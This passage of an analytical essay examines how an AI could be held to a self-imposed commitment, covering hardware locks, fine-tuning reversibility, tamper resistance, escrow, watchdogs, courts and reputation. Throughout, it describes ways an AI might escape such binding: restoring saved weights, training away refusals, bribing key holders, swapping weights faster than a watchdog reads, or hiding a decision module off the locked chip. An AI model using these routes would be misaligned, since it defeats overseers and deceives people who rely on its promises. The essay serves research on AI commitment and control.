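If the commitments last a year, each company could also agree to renew after nine months. A company that failed to renew would then give its rival three months' warning while still bound. The companies also have to decide who commits first, and Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns. If each has 100,000 chips and commits 10,000 at a time, neither will ever have committed over 10,000 more than its rival. The company that moves last might not commit its final batch, but the other could respond by not renewing.

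How firm these commitments are depends on who can change the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips might need new firmware every few months to keep working, so that engineers can fix security flaws. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a chip accepts an update only if enough of the parties named in advance have approved it, and an update can change the rules for accepting later ones. Enough of those parties acting together can therefore end any commitment early. Alice would be safe if the chip needed her approval, because she wouldn't release the AI from a promise to her. The same arrangement wouldn't work for a threat against her, because she and the AI would both approve the release once the threat had failed.

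The chips can't detect where their inputs come from or how people use their outputs. Petrie and colleagues warn that a company under a size limit could train several smaller models, each for a different type of question, and send each question to the right one. A chip running one of these models could not easily detect the others. They expect the smaller models to be less capable than a single large one, so limits could still work if the companies set them low enough. An AI could exploit the same weakness by running a module that behaves as promised on the locked chip while a module elsewhere makes the real decisions.

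Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that chips with the protection built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of design to displace older chips in leading AI work. Adding parts to existing chips would be faster, and changing only the firmware would be faster still, but a firmware change relies on whatever security the chips already have. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though progress on much simpler instruments for nuclear inspections has been slow, which is a reason for caution.

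### How long can the lock be trusted?

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat the protected areas of widely used chips. Petrie and Aarne say that start-up checks don't fully resist physical attack either. This matters more for a commitment than for most uses of these chips, because the threat is the operator. A bank that rents a server mainly fears strangers on the internet, but Alice fears the operator, who has physical access to the machine. Stronger enclosures make reversal more expensive but not impossible. And since a stolen signing key could be used to send false reports to everyone who relies on that chip, the expense has to exceed what the operator could gain by breaking all its promises together.

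Signatures can also fail without anyone touching the chip. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so rewriting the software won't fix them, but they don't affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

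If the weaknesses let someone forge signatures, that person could approve an update that releases the AI, or fake an attestation from a chip that doesn't exist. Researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, so a capable AI locked in this way might one day find a flaw in the lock without help.

At the end of November, Anthropic described a quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind two of the newer standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptography reviewers, says the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones that were already far out of reach. But the reviewers expect the attack to improve, and they advise designers to make each scheme quick to replace. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US National Security Agency gave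 similar advice on 2 December, stressing that the ability to replace an algorithm matters as much as its strength. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this ability crypto agility.

Making a lock's signature scheme replaceable conflicts with the purpose of the lock, because someone who can replace the scheme may also be able to replace the rule it protects. But a lock that nobody can update keeps its flaws. The NSA warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A contributor to the forum thread *Post-Quantum Cryptography* proposed the name "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" for cases where the factory fixes the keys a device trusts and nobody can change them in the field.

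The one-year lock avoids part of the problem because its fuses hold a hash and not a public key, so there is no update signature to forge. An attacker would have to construct a different program with the same hash, which is a separate mathematical problem. Stern (2026), in slides on the algorithms approved for US national security systems, lists plain hashing for checks inside hardware, such as secure start-up, and hash-based signatures for firmware. However, nobody can correct a mistake in the AI's program until the year is over. If the parties want to allow corrections, they can require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that a forger has to break both, and give Alice one of the keys.

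Attestation still needs signatures, but they only have to resist forgery while Alice is relying on the report. If her reward is due next week, a forgery that becomes possible next year can't hurt her. A longer lock is riskier. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. A one-year lock that started in December 2026 with the older methods would still be running months after both companies plan to stop using them.

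Encryption has to last the longest. If the AI encrypted its old weights and destroyed the key instead of deleting the file, anyone who kept the encrypted file could wait for a better attack. The agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. The old agent might be restored ten years later, when Alice's reward was long settled but any permanent promise the AI had made would still be in force.

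## How permanent are changes to a neural network?

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks with billions of weights and no separate utility function to edit. Developers first pretrain a network to predict an enormous amount of text. They then fine-tune it, training it for much less time on chosen examples, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. To bind itself to pay Alice, such a system would have to change the instructions it reads, the notes it keeps or the weights themselves. Each of these changes can be undone, though the effort required varies widely.

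### Instructions, memory and weights

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides a long-running AI agent into five layers and scores each on how easily someone can reverse a change to it.

| Layer | What it contains | Reversibility, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General knowledge and abilities | 0.02 |
| Alignment training | Refusals and other trained habits | 0.20 |
| Self-description | A text about its character that the agent reads every time it acts | 0.95 |
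| Memory | Notes from earlier interactions | 0.35 |
| Later weight changes | Training that the agent's own activity sets off | 0.10 |

Tallam chose the scores to illustrate the idea and did not measure them. Someone can reverse a change to the self-description by putting the old text back. Memory is harder to repair, because a person can read every note and still not know which ones affect the agent's decisions. Weights are harder still, because training makes small adjustments to a vast number of them, so there is no single line to delete. But the scores apply to repairing the layer itself, and someone who saved a copy beforehand can restore any layer by loading a file.

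Tallam also ran a small experiment on whether restoring one layer brings the old behaviour back. The agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. Its original self-description told it to be careful and open about uncertainty, and an edited version told it to be concise and decisive. In one phase, simulated users repeatedly asked for speed over completeness, and the agent decided what to store in its memory. It then answered five workplace questions, such as whether to release a barely tested software fix. Another model, gpt-4.1, scored from 1 to 7 how strongly each answer showed the edited style.

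| Condition | Self-description | Memories from the users who wanted speed | Score for the edited style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original | No | 2.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | No | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Yes | 7.0 |
| Restored | Original | Yes | 5.4 |

The edit raised the score by 5.0. After Tallam restored the original self-description, the score was still 3.4 above the baseline, so 68% of the change remained. The restored agent also matched its own self-description less closely, scoring 3.6 on a separate scale for that match, down from 7.0.

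This is a very small test, with one family of models, five handmade questions and an AI judge. The stored notes also included users' requests, so some of what survived may be the agent following those requests. Tallam presents the result as preliminary.

Even if the 0.68 figure is accurate, it gives Alice no protection. The weights never changed, so restoring the original self-description and deleting the memories would bring back the baseline agent. The change was hard to undo by restoring the self-description alone, but an agent that wanted its old behaviour back would know to delete the memories too. This residue makes reversal messier, but a commitment requires reversal to be difficult for an agent that is trying to do it.

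### Do networks drift back?

Changing the weights looks more permanent. Weights don't change without training, so a network keeps its fine-tuning indefinitely if nobody trains it further. But later training could undo the fine-tuning, and an AI that keeps learning can't avoid it.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argued that later training tends to pull a network back toward its pretrained behaviour, a tendency they called elasticity. They treated a language model as a way of compressing all the text it has learned from. A model of limited size compresses best by fitting the largest dataset well, even if it fits smaller ones badly. They derived that a small amount of new training worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the fine-tuning examples,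 the fit to the examples worsens roughly 10,000 times faster. They compared this to pulling two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

In one test of the idea, they saved versions of a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later versions to imitate earlier ones and earlier versions to imitate later ones. Training later versions to imitate earlier ones produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, though some of the gaps were tiny. In another test, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a wanted behaviour and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. The models with more of the wanted training started out better, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. Larger models and models with more pretraining also deteriorated faster at first.

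If this holds generally, Alice can't assume that an AI with ten times as much honesty training is ten times as hard to make dishonest. The evidence is limited, since the theory assumes a particular statistical shape for the data and the largest model had 13 billion weights. Later training also pulls the AI toward the pretrained network, which may not resemble the agent that made the promise or the one that existed just before it, so the AI could lose its commitment to Alice without getting its old goals back. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on this theory, found that the strongest pull comes from training examples that differ most from what the fine-tuned model would have produced. Choosing later training data carefully might therefore slow the drift.

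The later training can be unrelated to the original change. Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge or abilities. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that a network can recover content it had unlearned after training on harmless data that doesn't contain it. One explanation is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath, as Samyak Jain and colleagues argued in 2023.

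How much remains can depend on details that Alice would not see. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes an experiment in which the same model went through its earlier training in six different orders before unlearning. The model stopped reproducing the exact wording of the text it was meant to forget after all six, but stopped paraphrasing it after only two. So the same rewrite could produce commitments of different strength in two AIs with different training histories.

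Tests can also make forgetting look easier than it is. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that a model forgot facts from pretraining more slowly than facts researchers had recently taught it. An agent's long-standing dispositions are probably more like the pretrained facts. In classifiers, *FG-OrIU* (2026) found that retraining only the final part of the network restored 15% to 70% of the original performance on categories it had supposedly forgotten. The paper also reports that its own deeper forgetting method makes recovery infeasible, but outside testers have often disproved similar claims about language models.

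### Training that is meant to resist training

Companies that publish a model's weights have a problem much like Alice's. Anyone who downloads the weights can train away the model's refusals, and researchers have tried since about 2023 to build safeguards that survive this. Someone with the weights and a few computers is in much the same position as an AI that can write to its own weights, so tests of these safeguards give a rough idea of how hard it would be for the AI to undo a change to itself.

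Defences against harmful training have performed poorly. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sorted fifteen of them into two strategies. One tries to stop the training from working, and the other lets it work but tries to make it ruin the model's general abilities. They applied six defences to four models, then trained each model with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. In all 72 runs, the model became more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most severe runs on one model, the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528.

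One defence did hold on one model, keeping harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but that model's general ability started at only 0.43, compared with 0.66 for the undefended version. The strategy of ruining the model also worked poorly. In one run with a defence of this type, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 while general ability fell only from 0.57 to 0.50. An AI would probably accept that loss for a large enough reward.

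Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to the order of moves. The defender must choose a defence before releasing the model, and the attacker can then examine it and decide how long to train. Each defence they studied guards against a limited attack, such as a short simulated one, and nothing enforces the protection beyond that limit. The only escalation they tested was longer training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had already shown that two well-known defences could fail when testers changed minor details such as the random starting point or the training schedule.

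Other tests had similar results. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 models, five of which had special defences, to nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one kind raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 scale while reducing general ability by at most a tenth. The paper also cites a review which found that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that the best result under outside testing is several hundred. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the network has processed a small batch of examples.

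Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured how soon models treated with unlearning and tamper-resistant methods could again score above 60% on a test of sensitive biology. In the fastest setting they tried, models treated with one of nine methods needed about 20 to 66 training steps, while the same model untreated needed about 10. The most durable method therefore increased the number of steps six- or sevenfold.

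They also designed a lock that slows training so much that ordinary attempts break the model. The lock beat every earlier method in their tests. But they then proved that someone who understands it can restore fast training by making the model larger, and that the same is true of a broad class of locks that work by slowing training. The resources this takes grow only with the logarithm of the lock's strength, so squaring the strength only doubles them. This is especially a problem for self-commitment, because an AI that installed such a lock on itself would understand it fully.

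Alice would rarely have figures like these for a real system. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only leading open model with known published tests of harmful fine-tuning before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still describes tamper resistance as a central unsolved problem.

All these experiments concern refusals and knowledge. It is not known whether a change of goals would be more durable, but nothing in the results suggests that it would.

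### Leaving things out of the training data

If fine-tuning only hides what a model learned in pretraining, keeping the unwanted material out of pretraining is more durable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some, they first removed documents related to dangerous biology, about 8% of the pretraining documents in the strictest version. The filtered models knew little about the subject but otherwise performed as well as the unfiltered ones.

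The filtered models also resisted retraining for longer. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models still had not caught up with the unfiltered one. Existing safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid one such safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise reports that filtering makes a model more than ten times as resistant as the best alternatives.

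In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) went further by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless test topic. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, recovering the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after this filtering as after unlearning. With either method, though, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training effort to recover the knowledge.

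How long a filtered model resists further training also depends on how it is tested. Rosati and colleagues got one of the models from *Deep Ignorance* above their 60% threshold after about 126 steps in their fastest setting, but not after about 500 in a gentler one. The two groups used different tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but 10,000 steps is not a safe minimum.

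Running 10,000 training steps also takes little work. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more with little extra effort. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 if a chip rents for $3 an hour. An obstacle of that size would secure a promise only if breaking it were worth less than $100. They think good training data may be the bigger obstacle, since a widely used set of biology documents and test questions cost over $200,000 to make. An AI returning to its old behaviour may not face this cost, because records of the old agent's behaviour are already suitable examples.

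Filtering has other limits as a way to bind an AI. It can't change an existing network, so the AI would have to train a new one from scratch, which amounts to building a successor. A tendency to break promises is also probably harder to filter out than a branch of biology, because people write about broken promises in all kinds of texts. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could answer questions about the missing subject if they were given a passage containing the answer. Similarly, a new network with no trace of the old agent's plan for Alice's reward might still carry it out if someone gave it a written copy.

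### The saved earlier version

An AI can undo a rewrite without retraining if someone kept the earlier weights. Developers routinely save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, so that they can recover from a crash or a bad change. A model of 6.9 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can move it in about 11 seconds, compared with 17 hours for the retraining above, and the result is exactly the old agent. The number of training steps a change can withstand is therefore only an upper limit on how well it binds the AI, since the AI can use the easiest way to reverse it.

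Some developers openly keep old versions of their models as a matter of policy. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of every model the company has released publicly, and of future models that it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models, the interests of users who value a particular one, and the possibility that the models' own preferences matter morally. The company wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors" and described the step as low-cost.

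Some old versions also stay in use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company did not promise to do the same for every model. Storing old models is cheap, but the cost of running them for the public rises with each model added.

Suppose one of these models had promised Alice something before its developer retrained it to be more honest. If the developer kept the earlier weights, it can restore the model as it was before the retraining. Those weights are a risk to Alice only if the developer loads them or the model gets access to the developer's storage. She can at least ask the developer who has access, which she couldn't do about a copy she didn't know existed.

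If every copy were gone, rebuilding the exact network would be difficult, though possible with enough care. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what it would take: the training code, all the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software versions and the hardware. Even with all of these, the new weights may not match the old ones, because small differences in how chips round numbers and order their calculations add up. Hatta cites a 2022 study that exactly reproduced seven smaller models by recording and replaying the sources of randomness. But an inexact copy would be no safer for Alice, since any agent that takes back her reward would harm her.

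Hatta also proposes that a self-improving AI should keep a signed log that nobody can alter, containing every checkpoint, every change it made to its training code and every dataset it produced. This log would help Alice check what the AI had done to itself, but it would also contain every earlier version of the agent, ready to load. A log with only a hash of each checkpoint would let her confirm which version was running without preserving the old ones, although nobody could then examine an old version to find out what had changed.

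## Could outside parties hold an AI to its rewrite?

If copying a file could restore a neural network's old weights, an AI may never be able to show Alice that it can't change back. She doesn't need that assurance if somebody else will stop the AI from changing back or punish it for doing so. Borrowers could stop paying their mortgages, but most keep paying because the bank would take the house.

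Suppose an outside party notices a broken promise with probability d and then fines the AI an amount F. Once Alice has played Nice, cheating is worth 10 - dF to the AI and paying her is worth 6, so the fine deters cheating if dF is above 4. With an even chance of detection, the fine has to be above 8. If the outside party also makes the AI pay Alice when it is caught, a fine above 4 is enough at the same odds. Forced payment without a fine deters the AI only if detection is certain, because otherwise the AI sometimes gets away with cheating and never does worse than if it had paid.

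Alice now has to trust the outside party, so she needs to know what that party would gain by letting the AI off.

### Holding the reward

An AI that has hidden its money, or never had any, can ignore a fine. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), a design for markets in which AI agents do paid work, suggests that agents deposit computing time and lose it if they break a contract. Another option is escrow, where a neutral holder keeps the payment until someone has checked the work. The holder must not profit from a forfeited deposit, or it will have a reason to invent violations.

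In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) make the neutral holder a program called the Airlock. The agent works inside the Airlock, which holds any money and documents the contract covers. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The Airlock can be far simpler than the agent because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

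In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the passport go only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee. When the agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, the Airlock blocks the booking. It also rejects requests to send the passport to an address from a fake email and to pay the fee before the visa arrives. Once the visa and bookings are in place, it pays the fee without asking the family.

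Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract's terms hold however the agent behaves. The rewrite is therefore unnecessary, because once Alice's AI had put her reward in an Airlock, it could not keep the reward even if it restored its old goals.

Alice instead has to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. She also relies on a chip's attestation that this software is running, which somebody with physical access to the machine may be able to fake. Some terms, such as hotel ratings, need judgement. For these, the parties agree in advance on an "expert", such as a particular AI model with fixed instructions, and accept its verdict as true. The Airlock controls the reward only until it pays her, so it could not stop a second agent from taking the money from her a week later.

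### Arbitrators and go-betweens

Escrow suits a sum of money better than a promise to treat Alice fairly for ten years. Somebody may have to judge whether the AI means such a promise. Leskelä suggests that AIs could together build a powerful system to do this. If its builders were similarly capable, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased the system. It would have no goals of its own and would verify commitments without punishing anyone, which might make it acceptable to AIs that disagree about what the rules should be.

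The arbitrator would have to stay well ahead of the agents it judged, so it would need to grow as they did. Leskelä doubts that a modest lead would be enough. The human brain has tens of billions of neurons, yet nobody could predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain, and years of attempts to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, have mostly failed.

The gains from trade also have to cover the cost of the arbitrator. A kept promise is worth 6 to Alice's AI and 4 to Alice, 10 in total, so an arbitrator that costs 10,000 a year would have to make more than a thousand such promises possible every year. Leskelä thinks AIs might need one only during an unstable early period, after which most of the valuable commitments would already exist. But an arbitrator that checked the AI's intentions only when the AI made the promise would miss a later change of goals.

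Her less demanding alternative uses trust that already exists. Suppose A and B trust each other because they share many components, and B and C trust each other because of their history. A and C can then make agreements through B, even though neither understands the other. Trust weakens along the chain. If each link is 80% reliable, two links give Alice a 64% chance that the AI will pay, which is enough for her to play Nice. Three links give 51%, below the 56% she needs.

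B also has to prefer honesty to a bribe. The Myerson value, a standard way of dividing gains in a network, would give A, B and C a third each because the deal needs all three, so B would earn 3.33 from a deal worth 10. An AI that wanted B to vouch for a false promise could offer it up to 4 more, so B will stay honest only if being caught would make it lose more than one future deal.

Leskelä expects outside verification to help promises more than threats. Someone facing a threat can decline to pay for the careful check that would show it is real, while someone who wants a promise to be real has a reason to cooperate. She also suggests that the builders of an arbitrator could forbid its use for extortion.

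### Watchdogs and shared keys

Two AIs could build a watchdog, a small program with permission to read both AIs' code. Each AI can read the watchdog's code but not its working memory, so neither learns the other's secrets. The watchdog checks for forbidden changes, such as the removal of a penalty for breaking promises, and publishes only whether each AI is following the rules. It resembles Miller and colleagues' shared program, which reports only utility functions, but the watchdog keeps reading the code, so it can also detect changes made after the first inspection.

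An AI might fill its code with useless text so that the watchdog can't finish reading it. The watchdog can report this too, and the other AI can then withhold trust until the first one cleans up its code or gives the watchdog more computing time. But both AIs have to trust whoever runs the watchdog's machine, and they need to know that the code the watchdog reads is the code that is running.

The warning also has to come in time. If the watchdog takes an hour to read everything, an AI that can load its old weights, take the reward and put the edited weights back within a minute will probably go undetected. A rule that every edit must wait a day would solve this, but something has to enforce the wait.

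Outside parties could hold an AI to its rewrite with a lock that opens only when several people approve. Suppose any three of five key holders can approve a change, and each has an independent 10% chance of approving one they shouldn't. The chance that at least three would wrongly approve the same change is about 0.9%. Requiring all five would lower this to 0.001%, but a single lost key would block every repair.

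Whether the lock holds also depends on how much the holders would charge for their approvals. The AI gains 4 by breaking its promise, so it will pay up to 4 in bribes. If each holder would sell an approval for 1, the AI will buy its way out of a lock that requires three approvals but not one that requires five. If the holders all work for the same company, the AI may need to bribe only their employer. Alice's protection depends on who can change the chip's rules, which Petrie and colleagues point out could be anyone from its owner to a quorum of states.

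Rival blocs of states could each build part of the hardware that holds an AI to its rewrite. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a chip with two security processors that do the same job, one made by each bloc. If their outputs differ, the chip locks itself, so a back door in one processor is useless without a matching one in the other. The blocs could also nest their protective enclosures. A third party can trust the chip if it is confident that the blocs won't collude.

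Somebody would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely testing about one finished device in every thousand. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, there would be a 63% chance of testing at least one of them.

### Courts and treaties

Courts kept New South Wales from repealing its lock without a referendum. A court could likewise order a company not to restore an AI's old weights, or make the company compensate Alice if it did. A company has assets that a court can seize, but an AI generally isn't a legal person, as Ciliberto and colleagues note. Even if it were, a legal duty wouldn't by itself give the AI a reason to care about breaking its word.

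Contracts have gaps, and enforcing them costs money. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends naming the arbitrators, the standards of evidence and a cancellation period in advance, but warns that such remedies work only at human speed. Promises about future wealth are a particular problem. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, says that people in most common-law countries generally can't assign income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. Alice might therefore be unable to enforce a promise to share whatever the AI earns later.

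AI agents could also help their owners evade court enforcement. Suppose two companies agree to share their profits from AI. One company's AI could build a second agent that earns money elsewhere and sends it straight to the shareholders, bypassing the accounts that the other company could claim against. To prevent this, Cullen O'Keefe and others have proposed "law-following AI", agents that would be loyal to their owners but would refuse to break the law.

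*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, extends the proposal to states. A treaty is harder to enforce when AI agents do a state's work, because they replace officials who might have refused an illegal order, leaked it to the press or feared prosecution. Other states also can't easily tell whether an agent broke the treaty on orders or by its own choice, so they may assume the worst. The article proposes agents that follow instructions unless that would breach a particular treaty. States could then rely less on intrusive inspections of each other.

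A treaty-following agent is itself the product of a rewrite, and the state that deploys it may hold the weights. If a few hundred steps of training can remove a model's refusals, training can probably also remove the agent's refusal to break the treaty. Other states would still have to check which agents were in use.

### Reputation

If neither courts nor locks can enforce a promise, an AI may still keep it to protect its reputation. Suppose the AI makes the same deal with a new Alice every month. Its payoff is 6 if it keeps its promise, 10 if it breaks the promise and 0 if nobody trusts it. The table shows how much the AI must value next month's payoff, relative to this month's, to keep its promises.

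| What happens if the AI cheats | Weight on next month needed for honesty |
|---|---|
| Nobody trusts it again | 0.4 |
| Word gets out only after five broken promises, and then nobody trusts it again | 0.83 |
| Nobody trusts it for a month, and then everyone does | 0.67 |
| Everyone trusts it again once it rewrites itself, which lowers its payoff by 1 | No weight is enough |

The last row illustrates Miller and colleagues' argument that an AI able to rewrite itself has less reputation to lose. If it can regain everyone's trust for 1, it gains 4 each time it cheats and never needs to stop. Reputation is the weakest of these enforcers because a more convincing rewrite makes a bad record matter less. An AI might even skip the rewrite and return under a new name, so reputation also depends on identities that agents can't discard, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes.

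A record of kept promises is also weaker evidence when the stakes rise. Leskelä points out that an AI with long-term plans would keep small promises whether or not it meant to keep a large one, so a hundred kept promises worth 4 each are little evidence that it will keep one worth 4,000. If AIs are competing to expand, the greatest temptation to break a promise may come when one of them could eliminate the others, after which none would be left to judge its record.

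### Who binds the enforcer?

Enforcers face temptations too. Schlegel and Sun cite Akbarpour and Li's work on auctioneers who can profit from what bidders tell them. Many standard auctions then fail unless something also binds the auctioneer. If a second enforcer watches the first, someone has to watch the second, so institutions lead to the same regress of commitment as locks.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can, would make it technically feasible for an institution run by AI to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution could store digital copies of its goals in many places, compare them and repair any that had changed. It could also check the AIs that work for it against stored originals and replace any that had drifted.

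Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being damaged in a year, and the institution restores the majority version every year. If all damaged copies agreed with each other, which is the worst case, a set of three copies would fail about once in 3,400 years and a set of eleven about once in two billion years. This assumes that damage to each copy is independent. An attacker who could alter all of them at once would defeat the scheme, and an argument that misled one of the institution's AIs might mislead them all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore imagined an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers had set up and made strong enough to defend itself. If the stored originals are older than the rewrite that Alice relies on, restoring them would undo it.

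Forethought considers a similar enforcer for the United States and China, an impartial military run by AI systems that both countries design. In the past, any force strong enough to police great powers would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Its essay suggests that the motives of jointly designed AI systems might be easier to verify and harder to tamper with.

Dai thought that AIs rewriting themselves to share one goal might stop combining when only two groups were left, because no outside group would remain to verify the rewrites.

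The trouble may start earlier, when three equal groups remain. If two of them ask the third to verify their merger, honest approval would leave the third facing a rival twice its size, so it has a reason to falsely report that one of the two cheated.

Two remaining powers can act as each other's enforcer, which stops the regress because neither needs a higher one. Forethought gives three conditions for this to work. Each side must be able to observe the other's strength, no single breach can be decisive, and both must care enough about the future. Arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and inspections to meet the first condition. One treaty also limited missile defences, so that neither side could strike and then shelter from retaliation.

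The second condition depends on what the powers want. In Forethought's example, a power that wins outright controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser controls 1, while a deal gives each 5,000. Suppose a power that breaks the deal either wins or loses outright. If it values each tenfold increase equally, the deal is worth 3.7 to it, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so it keeps the deal unless its chance of winning is above about 92%. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may value every unit equally, in which case it would break the deal as soon as its chance of winning was above one half. Mutual monitoring would have to keep two such AIs almost exactly matched.

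It also fails if one side can build a decisive weapon in secret. Forethought suggests that each power could put AI systems in charge of retaliation, or let them damage its own side if it breaks the deal. But the other power would have to verify what those systems would do, which is the original problem again. A deal with an end date is easier to monitor, though both sides may race to become stronger before it comes up for renewal.

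Even when two powers hold each other to their agreement, they may not protect anyone else. If both had promised Alice a share of their resources, both would gain by agreeing to release each other from the promise, and she would have no one left to appeal to.

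## What does a commitment that cannot be undone cost?

Someone relying on an AI's promise is usually safer the harder it is for the AI to break it. But an unbreakable promise still binds the AI after circumstances have changed. Two AIs that bind themselves at the same time may also lock in conflicting demands. And if nobody can release an AI from its promises, its mistakes can't be corrected.

### When keeping the promise becomes a disaster

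Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of an emergency after Alice has played Nice, in which the AI needs the reward money to repair a dam, for example. Paying Alice would then leave the AI with -44 instead of 6, while keeping the reward would still be worth 10. Only the AI can tell whether there is an emergency.

| Type of commitment | AI's average payoff | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None, so Alice plays Mean | 0 | 0 |
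| The AI can't break its promise | 1 | 4 |
| Breaking the promise costs the AI 8 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| The AI can break the promise by paying Alice 9 | 5.5 | 4 |

With an unbreakable promise, the AI's expected payoff is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (-44) = 1, barely more than with no promise. With a reversal cost of 8, the AI still pays Alice in normal times, when the temptation to cheat is only 4. In an emergency the temptation is 54, so the AI breaks its promise and ends with 10 - 8 = 2. Alice still plays Nice, because her expected payoff is 0.9 × 4 - 0.1 × 5 = 3.1. The AI does best with a reversal cost high enough to stop it from cheating in normal times but low enough that it can break its promise in an emergency.

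In the last row, the AI pays Alice 9, which raises her payoff from -5 to 4, so she doesn't mind whether it keeps its promise. She also doesn't have to check its excuse, since the AI would never pay 9 to gain 4.

Economists call this the trade-off between credibility and flexibility. In *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003), Lohmann describes her 1992 model, in which a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to overrule the banker at a cost. In extreme circumstances, the banker gives way just enough that overruling is no longer worthwhile. The government therefore never has to use its power, yet that power makes policy more flexible. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, add that such a banker responds proportionately more strongly to large shocks than to small ones.

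A delegate holding Alice's reward could behave like this banker. Suppose the AI loses 8 if it overrules the delegate, and loses a share of the 54 equal to the share of the reward that Alice gets. In an emergency, the delegate would give Alice about 15% of the reward. The AI would end with 10 - 0.15 × 54, or about 2, which is what it would get by overruling the delegate. Alice gets something instead of nothing, and the AI doesn't waste 8 on overruling the delegate.

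A commitment can leave some freedom without including an exit. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a person who plans to save but will be tempted to spend, and who will learn private information before deciding, such as how urgent this year's expenses are. It gives conditions under which the best arrangement is to require a minimum level of saving and leave the person free to choose any amount above it.

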